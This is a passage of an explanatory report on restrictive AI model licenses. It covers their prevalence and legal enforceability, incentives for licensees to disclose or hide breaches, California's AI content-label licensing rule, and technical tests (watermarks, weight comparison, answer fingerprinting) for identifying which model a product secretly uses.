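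The paper doesn't state the denominator for these percentages, but it must be the number of licensed listings, because 61.5% of all listings would be more than a million, well above the number with any license. The 12.1% is therefore about 79,000 listings, or less than 5% of everything on the site.

These figures count every listing equally, whether it is Llama 4 or a student's experiment that nobody downloads. That may be why restrictions were more common, at roughly a fifth, among the 500 top models in the study cited at the beginning.

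More than a million listings had no license. Some of these may be copies of restricted models, since Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the original terms changed or missing. A company that downloads such a copy might not know the model is restricted. Google wrote its terms to apply to Gemma wherever someone obtained it, but a company that never saw the terms has a good argument that it never agreed to them.

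McDuff and colleagues describe the use of restrictive licenses as growing. They cite their earlier study, in which the share of models with such licenses rose from almost none to more than 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. The later study's figure is 12.1%, but this may reflect a different way of counting, so the two figures don't show whether the share has risen or fallen since. Individual developers have both added and dropped restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion was first released with use restrictions, then under an open-source license, and later with restrictions again. The Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license.

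McDuff and colleagues' main complaint is that licensors can't tell whether anyone obeys these licenses, and they call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking." Open-source projects look for violations with automated code scanners, manual reviews and reports from the community. A scanner may find restricted code inside a product, but it can't detect whether the owner uses the product to write disinformation. A university group that releases a model probably can't investigate, though a large company may be able to. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for complaints, like the question-and-answer sites that open-source developers use.

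They also built a free tool that generates custom licenses from a menu of 25 restrictions. People used it to create 308 licenses in 14 months with hardly any advertising, so writing a restriction is evidently much easier than finding out whether licensees follow it.

### The case against enforceability

Even a licensor that finds a breach may have little legal power over the licensee. Henderson and Lemley examine the parts of an AI system that a developer might own and find a problem with each.

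- **Outputs.** The US Copyright Office requires a human author. It compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and the developer of the model has even less to do with a particular output than the person who wrote the prompt.
- **Weights.** Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. Copyright also doesn't protect procedures or methods of operation, and weights may be exactly that.
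- **Training data.** A developer could argue that its model is a protected compilation of the data. But it usually doesn't own the data, and the argument would help authors who are suing it for copying their work.
- **Software.** Copyright probably covers the code that runs the model, but users can replace it with other code.

Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no programmer types them, so one could argue that it should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates object code from a program that a human wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. That distinction seems reasonable, but a court could still decide that the developer's choices during training are creative enough for copyright.

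Terminating a license has little effect if copyright doesn't cover the model's weights. A copyright license permits what the law would otherwise forbid. If the law doesn't forbid copying the weights, the licensee doesn't need permission, and the developer can rely only on the licensee's promise to delete them.

In March 2023, Meta sent takedown requests under US copyright law to people hosting unofficial copies of Llama. Henderson and Lemley report that it eventually gave up because the model had spread widely and people had begun to contest the requests.

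A promise in a contract might not be enforceable either. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress left free for everyone to use.

Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the website Genius accused Google of breaching its terms by copying song lyrics that Genius had transcribed but didn't own. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim because it was too similar to a copyright claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal trial judge in California held that the social media company X couldn't use its terms to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts. He thought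 X was trying to create its own private copyright system.

The California case, *X Corp.*, matters for Llama and Gemma because both licenses specify California law and courts. Google's terms specify the courts of Santa Clara County, which is in the federal district where the *X Corp.* judge sat. His decision shows how another judge might view a dispute over a model, though it wouldn't bind that judge.

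Whether a licensor can enforce its license may depend on which term the licensee breaks. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on training competing models the least likely to be enforceable, because they closely resemble control over copying and also raise antitrust problems. They think naming rules and limits on commercial use are also open to challenge, though less so if a court treats them like a promise to pay. Restrictions on harmful uses have a better chance because they can protect something other than the right to copy, as a ban on impersonating real people does.

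A licensor's legal position is therefore weakest where its commercial interest is greatest, in stopping competitors from training on its outputs, because a court may refuse to enforce that restriction. It might win a case about a dangerous use, but would gain little from bringing it. Henderson and Lemley still expect developers to enforce their terms against competitors long before they enforce restrictions on harmful uses.

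A developer that wins a lawsuit over a breach might not recover much money. If it gives its weights away, its losses from a forbidden use are hard to measure. The licensee may also be an individual who can't pay.

Developers have another reason to avoid court. Many of them train their models on material from websites, sometimes against the websites' terms. A developer that persuaded a judge to enforce its own terms strictly would strengthen the case of websites that sue it for breaking theirs. If it lost, other licensees would learn that they could ignore the same terms.

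### The case for enforceability

Most American courts do treat terms of use as contracts if users had reasonable notice of them, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. Anyone who downloads Llama from the official page has to accept the license first. Preemption is also much less of an obstacle in the many courts that follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision by the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court. The decision held that an ordinary contract isn't equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who made it while copyright binds everyone.

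Google tries to reach people who get a model from someone else by requiring distributors to make their customers agree to the same prohibited uses. But the resulting contract is between the distributor and the customer, so Google may depend on the distributor to enforce it, and the distributor may have no particular wish to sue its own customers.

A company that hosts its own model can often enforce its usage policy by cutting off a user's access, whether or not a court would uphold the policy. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president.

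Terms that a court might not enforce may also deter companies. Contractor and colleagues count on cautious corporate lawyers, who don't have to believe that Meta would win a lawsuit to advise against using Llama 4 in a forbidden way. They can advise against it because a lawsuit would cost more than using one of the many Apache-licensed models now available.

One example suggests that people do take such terms seriously. The image-generation company Midjourney once warned users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property that "we're going to come find You and collect that money." Researchers studying whether image models reproduce copyrighted work complained that such terms discouraged their research, and Midjourney removed the warning. Henderson and Lemley think a court would probably have had trouble with it. The warning worried people whose work was useful to the public, but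 the episode doesn't show that it stopped any infringers.

Henderson and Lemley's argument is convincing for bans on training with a model's outputs, especially when enforced against someone who never accepted the terms. It is weaker for a company that clicked "I Accept" and then used the model for a clearly prohibited and harmful purpose. McDuff and colleagues noted in 2025 that restrictions on use still hadn't been tested in court, so neither a licensee nor a licensor can be confident of how a court would rule.

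### How doubtful terms affect disclosure

Weak terms make it safer for a licensee to disclose a breach, since it is less likely to lose the model, but they also make it safer to hide one. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a court would enforce the license with probability e. Disclosing without a right to cure then costs 10e on average, and hiding costs 0.5 + 12pe, where p is the chance of discovery. A licensee that discloses under a right to cure still pays 1 to fix the breach.

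| Chance that the terms hold up (e) | Cost of disclosing without a cure | Without a cure, hiding pays up to a discovery chance of | With a cure for those who come forward, hiding pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 79% | 4% |
| 50% | 5 | 75% | 8% |
| 20% | 2 | 63% | 21% |
| 10% | 1 | 42% | 42% |

If the licensee has no right to cure a breach, halving the chance of enforcement hardly changes its choice between disclosing the breach and hiding it, because the expected losses from disclosure and from being caught both halve. The licensee still hides the breach unless discovery is very likely.

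When a license gives licensees the right to cure a breach, they are less willing to disclose one if the terms might not hold up. A 5% chance of discovery is enough to make a licensee disclose if the terms are certain to hold up, but the chance of discovery has to exceed 21% if the terms have only a 20% chance of holding up. If the terms have only a 10% chance of holding up, the right to cure makes no difference, because fixing the breach costs as much as the licensee expects to lose by admitting it and fixing nothing. A licensor that offers a cure therefore also needs a credible threat against licensees that don't use it.

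However, weak terms should reduce active concealment. Removing notices or disguising a model costs money, and a company will pay only to prevent a large enough loss. If the terms are certain to hold up, spending 0.5 on concealment is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of discovery by just over 4 percentage points. The required cut rises to 21 points if the terms have a one in five chance of holding up. Many licensees with weak terms would continue the breach without mentioning it.

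The calculation covers only legal risk. A company may also have promised its customers that it has the rights to everything in its product, and they may be upset by a breach even if no court would punish it. For a hosted model, e is close to 100% in practice, because the host can cut off access itself. Doubts about the law should therefore mainly affect the behavior of companies that run the weights on their own machines, whose breaches are also the least likely to be discovered.

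### How doubtful terms affect monitoring

A licensor gains little from finding a breach it can't act on. In the inspection game, terms that may not be enforceable have the same effect as inspections that often miss breaches, because in both cases only some inspections lead to a penalty. If every inspection finds the breach but courts enforce the terms only half the time, the equilibrium breach rate rises from 20% to 40%, and so does the inspection rate.

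An inspection of a licensee in breach leads to a penalty only if the test identifies the licensor's model and a court enforces the terms, so the two probabilities multiply. If each is one half, only a quarter of these inspections lead to a penalty, and the breach rate and the inspection rate both rise to 80%. If either probability falls much further, the licensor does better by not inspecting. So better detection tools, which McDuff and colleagues call for, would help a licensor with weak terms less than one whose terms a court will enforce.

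A licensor that can't take a breach to court still has other options. It can name the licensee publicly, refuse to sell it access to a newer hosted model, or offer it a paid license, which the licensee might accept to avoid legal uncertainty. These options are more useful to a large developer with other products to withhold than to a university group that released a single model.

Audit rights might be easier to enforce than many of the restrictions they would help to police. Copyright law is less likely to override a promise to keep usage records and show them to an auditor, on Henderson and Lemley's reasoning, because such a promise has little to do with copying. Meta and Google could have asked every licensee for one. A company with millions of licensees could audit only a few of them, but it could limit the requirement to large commercial users, as Meta and Moonshot AI do with some other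 rules.

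## California's rule on licensees that remove AI content labels

The Llama and Gemma licenses let the developer decide how to respond to a breach. For 59 days, however, California law required a developer to revoke a license within 96 hours of finding out that the licensee had disabled the hidden labels an AI system adds to its images, video or audio. The licensee had no right to fix the system first. Since September 30, 2026, the developer has been able to give the licensee a chance to correct the system instead.

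Lawmakers wanted the labels to help people recognize AI-generated media, but the labels also identify the model. Each one must include the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Software can read this information, though viewers can't see it. A licensee that disables the labels also removes evidence of which model it uses. The labeling duty doesn't cover text, so it doesn't affect a company that hides which model runs its chatbot.

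### From revocation to notice

The rule began with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), or SB 942, which created the California AI Transparency Act. The governor approved the bill on September 19, 2024. The act applied to any "covered provider," meaning anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users.

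The *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), reproduced in full in AGORA, a database of AI laws, required a provider to bind its licensees by contract to keep the system able to add labels. If the provider knew that a licensee had disabled this ability, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours, even if the licensee could have restored the labels quickly. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

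SB 942 was due to take effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), or AB 853, delayed it to August 2, 2026 and left the 96-hour rule unchanged. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* noted that lawmakers were by then already working on a replacement, Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000). Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* still included the 96-hour rule on September 7. SB 1000 became law on September 30 as Chapter 861 of that year's statutes and took effect immediately because it was an urgency measure.

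| Version | Provider's deadline | What the provider had to do | Licensee's chance to correct the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024), start date moved by AB 853 (2025) | 96 hours | Revoke the license | None |
| SB 1000, March 26, 2026 draft | 48 hours | Revoke the license | None |
| SB 1000, June 9, 2026 draft | 72 hours | Terminate the license | None |
| SB 1000 as enacted | 72 hours | Terminate the license or send a notice | 96 hours after a notice |

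Under the enacted text (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026), a licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to either correct the system or stop using it and making it available, and to tell the provider which it did. If the provider receives no report, or the licensee reports doing neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General, but the text sets no deadline for doing so. The text also states that providers don't have to monitor or investigate what licensees do with their systems.

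Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the change as replacing revocation with a process of notice, remediation and reporting. This is an accurate description of the new process, but a provider can still terminate the license immediately.

SB 1000 also removed the requirement that the provider make the licensee promise, in the license contract, to keep the labels working. The provider now only has to inform the licensee of its legal obligations when it grants the license. A licensee could therefore disable the labels without breaching its license, unless the provider has added its own term about them.

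### The reasons on record

Legislative committees explained some of these changes but not others. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) reported the cut from 96 to 48 hours but gave no reason for it. It described the bill generally as cleaning up the Act and responding to stakeholders' concerns. Neither the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) nor the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) gave a reason for the cut.

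The June draft extended the deadline to 72 hours, limited the rule to "identifiable" licensees and added the clause on monitoring. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), staff wrote that the bill was updating its licensing language "to ensure compatibility with common licensing practices." They didn't name the practices or explain the choice of 72 hours. They presented the monitoring clause as a clarification, and SB 942 had indeed never required anyone to monitor licensees.

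The option to send a notice appeared after the committee's hearing on June 16, so the committee's analysis can't explain it. The committee did quote a letter from TechNet, a technology industry association that had opposed SB 942 in 2024 and now offered conditional support. TechNet objected that the June draft put "the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers" and asked for licensees to have direct duties. It also wanted an exemption for systems supplied to businesses.

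The enacted law directly requires licensees to respond to a notice, but it has no general exemption for business customers. It therefore meets part of TechNet's request, though these documents don't show that the letter led to the change. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), published on the day of signing, describes the bill as a response to evolving technology and a way to help Californians identify AI-generated material, but doesn't mention licensees.

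Lawmakers may have realized that mandatory revocation discourages licensees from admitting violations. But none of the 2026 analyses discusses self-reporting, so the new rule's effect on it could be unintended.

### A licensee that finds its own violation

Suppose a photo-editing company with 200,000 users licenses an image generator and runs it on its own servers. Its engineers remove the step that adds AI content labels because it slows the app down. A few weeks later, a compliance officer finds out, but the provider still doesn't know.

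Under the original rule, if the company told the provider at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the provider had to revoke the license by 9 a.m. on Friday. The Act didn't prohibit the provider from granting a new license once the company had repaired the system, but the company couldn't count on getting one.

The company would have done better to restore the labels and say nothing. The provider's duty to revoke the license applied to a system that was "no longer capable" of adding labels, so a company that repaired its system before confessing could argue that the provider had no reason to revoke. But confessing would still have gained it nothing, because it had broken only its contract. It had too few users to be a covered provider, and its own duty under the Act began after revocation.

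Under the enacted rule, the provider has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to terminate the license or send a notice. If it sends the notice at the last moment, the company has until 9 a.m. the following Monday to restore the labels and report that it has done so. It could be back in compliance a week after disclosing the violation, with its license intact.

But the licensee has no right to this outcome, because the provider decides whether to send a notice. The effect on disclosure therefore depends on how the provider makes that decision. The table below uses the numbers from the earlier disclosure model, in which the license is worth 10, an open repair costs 1 and hiding the breach costs 0.5. The licensee loses 12 if the provider discovers the breach and terminates the license.

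| Rule and provider's practice | Cost of disclosing | Loss if the provider discovers the breach | Hiding pays up to a discovery chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, revocation required | 10 | 12 | 79% |
| New rule, provider terminates half of all licensees in breach | 5.5 | 6.5 | 77% |
| New rule, provider terminates one in ten | 1.9 | 2.1 | 67% |
| New rule, provider always sends a notice | 1 | 1 | 50% |
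| New rule, notice for licensees that come forward and termination for the rest | 1 | 12 | 4% |

The new law by itself does fairly little to encourage disclosure, because it treats a licensee that reports itself the same as one the provider catches. Even if the provider always sends a notice, a licensee has little reason to disclose a violation that is hard to find. But the law lets a provider promise in its license to send notices to licensees that report themselves and to terminate those it catches, a promise it could not have kept under the original rule. With that promise in place, disclosure would be the better choice for a licensee whenever the chance of discovery was above about 4%.

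Quietly restoring the labels may still be the company's best option, unless the provider might later learn of the old violation and punish it. Most lawmakers probably cared about getting the labels back, which this does, but nobody outside the company learns that it distributed unlabeled images for several weeks.

### The provider's side of the case

Under the original rule, a provider that found that the labels were missing had to give up the photo company's fees, so it had good reason not to look. The new rule removes most of that cost, because the provider can send a notice and keep the customer. But the provider still gains little from catching the violation, since the harm falls mainly on people who mistake an unlabeled image for a real one. Many providers will still have no reason to look, and the law confirms that they don't have to.

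Even after a licensee confesses, a provider might prefer to terminate the license, for example because the photo company has become a competitor. Termination is also less work, since a provider that sends a notice must track the reply and may have to report its own customer to the Attorney General. Providers will probably do this extra work for customers whose fees matter to them, so a small licensee has less reason to expect a notice and less reason to come forward.

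### Knowing, and knowing who

Both versions of the rule apply only when a provider "knows" about the change to its system, and the Act doesn't define "knows." Suspicion alone probably isn't enough, but a provider that deliberately avoids confirming a strong suspicion might be treated as knowing under the doctrine of willful blindness discussed earlier.

Missing labels are easier to check for than most breaches. The provider, or anyone else, could open an account with the photo company, generate an image and run it through the free tool that providers must offer for reading their labels. But the tester can't tell from a missing label whose system made the image, so they must already suspect that it came from a particular provider's system.

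An unlabeled image also doesn't prove that the licensee altered the system. Screenshot tools, file compression and image editors can easily strip watermarks, according to the Assembly committee's 2026 analysis. A provider told about an unlabeled picture on social media could reasonably reply that it doesn't know how the label disappeared. A tip from a former engineer who removed the labeling code would be much harder to dismiss.

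Until January 1, 2029, the Act exempts systems that mainly serve as assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for someone who can't speak, so these systems don't have to add labels. Providers that falsely claim this exemption face a penalty of $50,000 a day, ten times the usual amount.

Since SB 1000, the provider must also know that an "identifiable" licensee made the change. If an anonymous user posts an altered copy of a model online, the provider may know what happened without knowing who did it. The Act doesn't specify how hard a provider must try to identify someone. The provider has no duty to investigate, so it can probably rely on the information it already has. This slightly favors providers that collect little information about their licensees, because a provider that asks for a legal name and company at download will have more identifiable licensees.

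### Penalties

A provider that breaks the rule owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If it knows about one altered system and does nothing for a year, it owes about $1.8 million, plus the other side's legal fees if it loses in court. Under the original rule, a provider might have accepted that cost to keep a customer that paid it $5 million a year. Now it can meet its duty by sending a notice, so it has no reason to accept the cost.

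Licensees have faced different penalties in each version:

- **SB 942.** Only providers paid the $5,000 penalty. A licensee that kept using the system after revocation faced a court order to stop and the other side's legal fees.
- **AB 853.** The penalty applied to any "violator" of the Act, which seems to include licensees, and the court order remained available.
- **SB 1000.** The penalty still applies to any violator, but the bill removed the clause on court orders against licensees. The Attorney General might still seek one under other laws.

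The clause that counts each day as a separate violation names providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, but not licensees. A licensee that ignores a notice may therefore owe $5,000 only once or twice, which wouldn't deter a company that earns much more from selling unlabeled images.

The photo company might face larger penalties if it counts as a provider itself. SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, and the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this would extend the labeling duty to people who download and modify open-source systems. If a court agreed that the company "produces" the altered system it offers to the public, it would owe $5,000 for every day without labels, or $150,000 for 30 days.

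Correcting the system after a notice wouldn't cancel that debt, because the law has no amnesty for the earlier violation. The provider doesn't have to tell the Attorney General about a licensee that fixed its system and reported the fix, but the notice and the licensee's reply would be written evidence of the violation. A careful lawyer might advise the licensee to restore the labels and say nothing, even if the provider has promised to be lenient.

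### Models that licensees can download

A licensee that uses an image generator through the provider's servers usually can't change the code that adds the labels. The licensee can still remove labels from finished files, but that doesn't modify the system, so the licensing rule probably doesn't apply. On the same day as SB 1000, the Governor of California announced a separate ban on deleting digital watermarks.

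The licensing rule therefore matters mainly for models that licensees run themselves, where the provider has the least control. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already warned in *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) that people can easily alter a tool whose code and parameters are public.

The original rule was also a poor fit for permissive licenses. The Apache 2.0 license, for example, describes its copyright permission as irrevocable and doesn't require anyone to preserve content labels. A provider that released an image model under Apache 2.0 would have struggled to add the required promise or revoke the license afterward. Under SB 1000, the provider can send a notice without changing the license.

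For a downloadable model, a notice may be more effective than termination. Under SB 942, any licensee that lost its license had to stop using the system. In the enacted text of SB 1000, the duties to stop and report apply only to a licensee that "receives a notice." If a provider terminates the license without sending a notice, the licensee may breach its contract by continuing to use the model, but it doesn't violate this part of the Act, so the provider has no noncompliance to report to the Attorney General. A provider that wants the state's help should therefore send a notice, whether or not it also terminates the license.

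From January 1, 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host systems that don't add the required labels. The ban could make altered copies harder to find, but it won't affect copies that people have already downloaded. It applies only if the website knows that a system doesn't add the labels, so someone who posts an altered model has a reason not to mention the change.

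### Evidence of the effect on disclosure

No data yet show which version of the rule leads to more disclosure. The first was in force for less than two months, and the second has been in force only slightly longer. Lawsuits may not provide much evidence about the first version either, because SB 1000 ends any suit filed before it took effect if the conduct would be legal under the new rule. For example, it would end such a suit against a provider that promptly warned a licensee in August instead of revoking its license.

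Reports to the Attorney General could eventually show how many licensees ignored a notice. They won't normally include licensees that repaired their systems and said so, licensees whose providers simply ended their licenses, or violations that no provider discovered. The number of reports could rise just because SB 1000 extended the Act to many smaller developers. To compare the two versions of the rule, researchers would need to know how providers learned of each violation, and neither requires providers to record that.

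## Technical tests of whether a hidden model can be identified

California's labels can name the system that made an image, but text has no such label. A licensor that suspects another company's product runs on its language model therefore has to look for traces of the model. It can put a mark in the model before release, compare the suspected model's weights with its own, or compare the two models' answers. The best of these tests work well on models that nobody has tried to disguise. Comparing weights is the most reliable, but a company hiding its use of a model has no reason to share them. None of the tests shows whether the use was allowed.

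### Marks placed before release

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A watermark makes some candidates slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but over a long enough text the favored choices form a pattern that software can detect. A company that hosts its own model can add the watermark while the model writes. Users of an open-weight model control how it chooses tokens, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights.

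*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) marks a model's text by changing only the model's last layer, which gives each candidate token its score. The developer releases the marked version and keeps the original layer private. To test a text, the developer calculates how likely each token is under both versions, without needing to know the prompt. A text that is consistently more likely under the marked version probably came from it. On two models with about 7 billion parameters, the test caught at least 99% of marked texts at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of unmarked ones. The method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public, so Meta couldn't use it for Llama 4 now.

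Licensees often change a model before they use it. They may compress it to save memory or fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested the OpenStamp mark after such changes, using passages of only 64 tokens. They still detected the mark in 85.6% to 94.8% of passages after storing the weights less precisely or removing the smallest 30%. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, they detected it in 28.8% of passages on one model and 11.6% on the other. Longer passages should improve detection, because evidence adds up with each token. But *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports the same pattern for other marks, and detection kept falling as fine-tuning continued.

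Shekhar and colleagues had no false alarms in 500 unmarked passages per model, which is encouraging but consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. The passages all came from the original versions of the same models, and Bakshi and colleagues warn that the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A licensor would want to know how the test performs on human writing and rival models before accusing anyone.

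A developer can also train a model to give secret replies to certain prompts. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier designs. In one, the developer sends eight random strings and identifies the model if at least one produces a secret key. In the other, the developer asks 1,024 ordinary questions with unusual answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany, and counts how many of those answers the suspect model gives. Both work through an ordinary chat window. A secret key is easier to explain to a judge than a statistical score, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to produce it by accident.

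### Comparing weights

A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. Two companies that train the same design on the same data will therefore end up with recognizably different weights, while the weights of a fine-tuned copy still resemble those of the original model.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units. If the models are unrelated, the matches come out in random order. For each layer, the test calculates how likely such an orderly result would be by chance, then combines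 these probabilities across all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models that share the design of the 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. The test also did not flag as related two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts.

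When two models have the same design and neither is disguised, the test's false alarm rate is known in advance. A licensor could have set that rate at one in a billion and still caught every related pair tested. A second version of the test works despite some disguises and changes of design, but it does not have an exact false alarm rate.

A licensor can start with a sample of a model's weights, since the full files are large. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that reads about 1% or 2% of a typical model's weights and compares them with a database of well-known base models. The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 3%. In a separate check, the tool found no match for a model whose developer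 had expanded it from 32 layers to 48, although the parent was in the database.

Such a scan is useful on Hugging Face, where more than 60% of models don't document their parentage, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. A licensor could look there for copies of its model uploaded under another name or without the license. But it can't scan a model that a company runs on private servers.

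Weight comparison also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, because the two models share no weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent in their test. A match doesn't show who copied whom, since both models may descend from a third.

Even a high similarity score means little without a baseline. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between features of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the figure for days until they saw it next to scores for unrelated pairs of models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

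### Comparing answers

A licensor that can only send questions to a product has to compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated control models. They record only the first token of each answer and count how often the suspect's token matches each other model's. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches every control, they conclude that it is derived from that parent.

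In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. On the larger of two sets of models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of derived models it found from 56% to 77%. However, the share of positive results that were correct fell from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities between unrelated models.

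The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than one in ten positive results on the larger set were correct. Two medical models may give similar answers because they learned from similar texts, so a licensor of a medical model that uses only general-purpose models as controls could wrongly conclude that another medical model was derived from its own.

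*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the licensor's model gets wrong in a distinctive way. The model must prefer the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. A suspect model that makes many of the same unusual mistakes is probably related to the licensor's model.

On 770 pairs from 56 models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false alarm rate. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. The detection rate was 93.5% in another trial, in which the researchers varied the instructions and other settings around the models, as a company does when building a product.

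Earlier methods did much worse on the same 770 pairs. The best two, one of which was Nikolić and colleagues' test, caught 19.4%. This seems to be mainly because some models received the questions as plain text and others in a chat format. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text throughout, the best earlier method caught 81.6%. A detection rate therefore depends as much on how the trial is set up as on the test, and a licensor should be wary of applying any of these figures to a real product.

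Zhang and colleagues' figures also have limits. Only 672 of the pairs were unrelated, so a 1% false alarm rate means about seven mistakes. The largest models had 14 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial product. The test also requires a product that will answer exam questions, and an airline's chatbot that discusses only flights may refuse.

A much simpler test uses one-word answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked 165 models to name a random number, color, animal or city, among other things, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favors different answers. With the threshold set to make both error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With a fifth of the questions, both rates rose to 10.6%.

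Each genuine match paired two halves of the same model's answers, so these rates don't apply to a fine-tuned copy. Bruckner used the answers to guess each model's family and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. This is accurate enough to provide a lead but not to support an accusation.

Bruckner also found that a flagship model sold under a proprietary brand gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. A licensor would want to find this kind of hidden use, but it may not be a breach. If the Qwen model has a permissive license, the seller may just have preferred not to mention the model.

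Audits of resellers show that some companies misstate which model they run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 services that resold access to well-known models, and 45.83% failed to match the model they advertised. Two services sold as GPT-5 behaved more like the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. These resellers were deceiving customers who expected a better model, whereas a licensee in breach hides its use of a model from the model's developer. The same tests apply to both, but a tester auditing a reseller can check for the advertised model, while a licensor starting with an unlabeled product has no such claim to test.

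Similar tests exist for images, which could help where a licensee has disabled an image generator's labels. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) describes a test that uses eight images at a time. When it compares a set from a base model's family with a set from outside it, the test ranks the family's set higher about 92% of the time. The tester has to be sure that the images in a set all come from the same generator, because including two from another generator raised one version's false alarm rate to about 26%.

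The methods differ widely in what they need:

| Test | Access to the suspect | Preparation | Work per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark (Bakshi and colleagues) | A sample of its text | Mark the model before release and keep the original weights private | Run both versions over the text |
| Secret replies | Ability to send questions | Train in the replies before release | 8 to 1,024 questions |
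| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Full weights | None | Compare every layer |
| Weight scan (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Weights that are online | Database of 37 base models | About two minutes on a laptop |
| First tokens (Nikolić and colleagues) | Ability to send questions | Choose unrelated control models | 3,000 prompts, or 500 carefully selected ones |
| Unusual mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Ability to send questions | About 4.5 minutes to select the questions | 160 questions, 38 seconds |
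| Single words (Bruckner) | Ability to send questions | Collect answers from a trusted copy | About 120 to 600 one-word answers |

These tests are inexpensive. Bruckner's whole survey cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model. Investigating the results afterward costs more than running the tests.

All the tests are less reliable when a licensee tries to defeat them. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to avoid detection, as do Zhang and colleagues. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review for governments, concludes that people can remove or forge watermarks and similar signals in AI-generated content fairly easily. The published detection rates are therefore best read as rates for companies that don't disclose a model, and as upper limits for companies that actively conceal one.

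### How many flagged products are guilty

Imagine that a licensor tests 1,000 products, of which 2%, or 20, secretly use its model. The test detects 90% of the products that use the model and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is roughly the performance that Zhang and colleagues report. It would flag 18 of the 20 products that use the model and about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the 28 flagged products would be false alarms.

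The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common hidden use is. If 10% of the products used the model, the same test would flag 90 real users and 9 innocent companies, so 91% of its flags would be correct. If only 0.2% did, it would flag about 2 real users and 10 innocent companies. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

This is also why a licensor can't rely on the finding in Nikolić and colleagues' study that 90% to 95% of positives were correct. In their larger set, 383 of the 531 models were derived from another model, so derived models were far more common than they would be among ordinary products.

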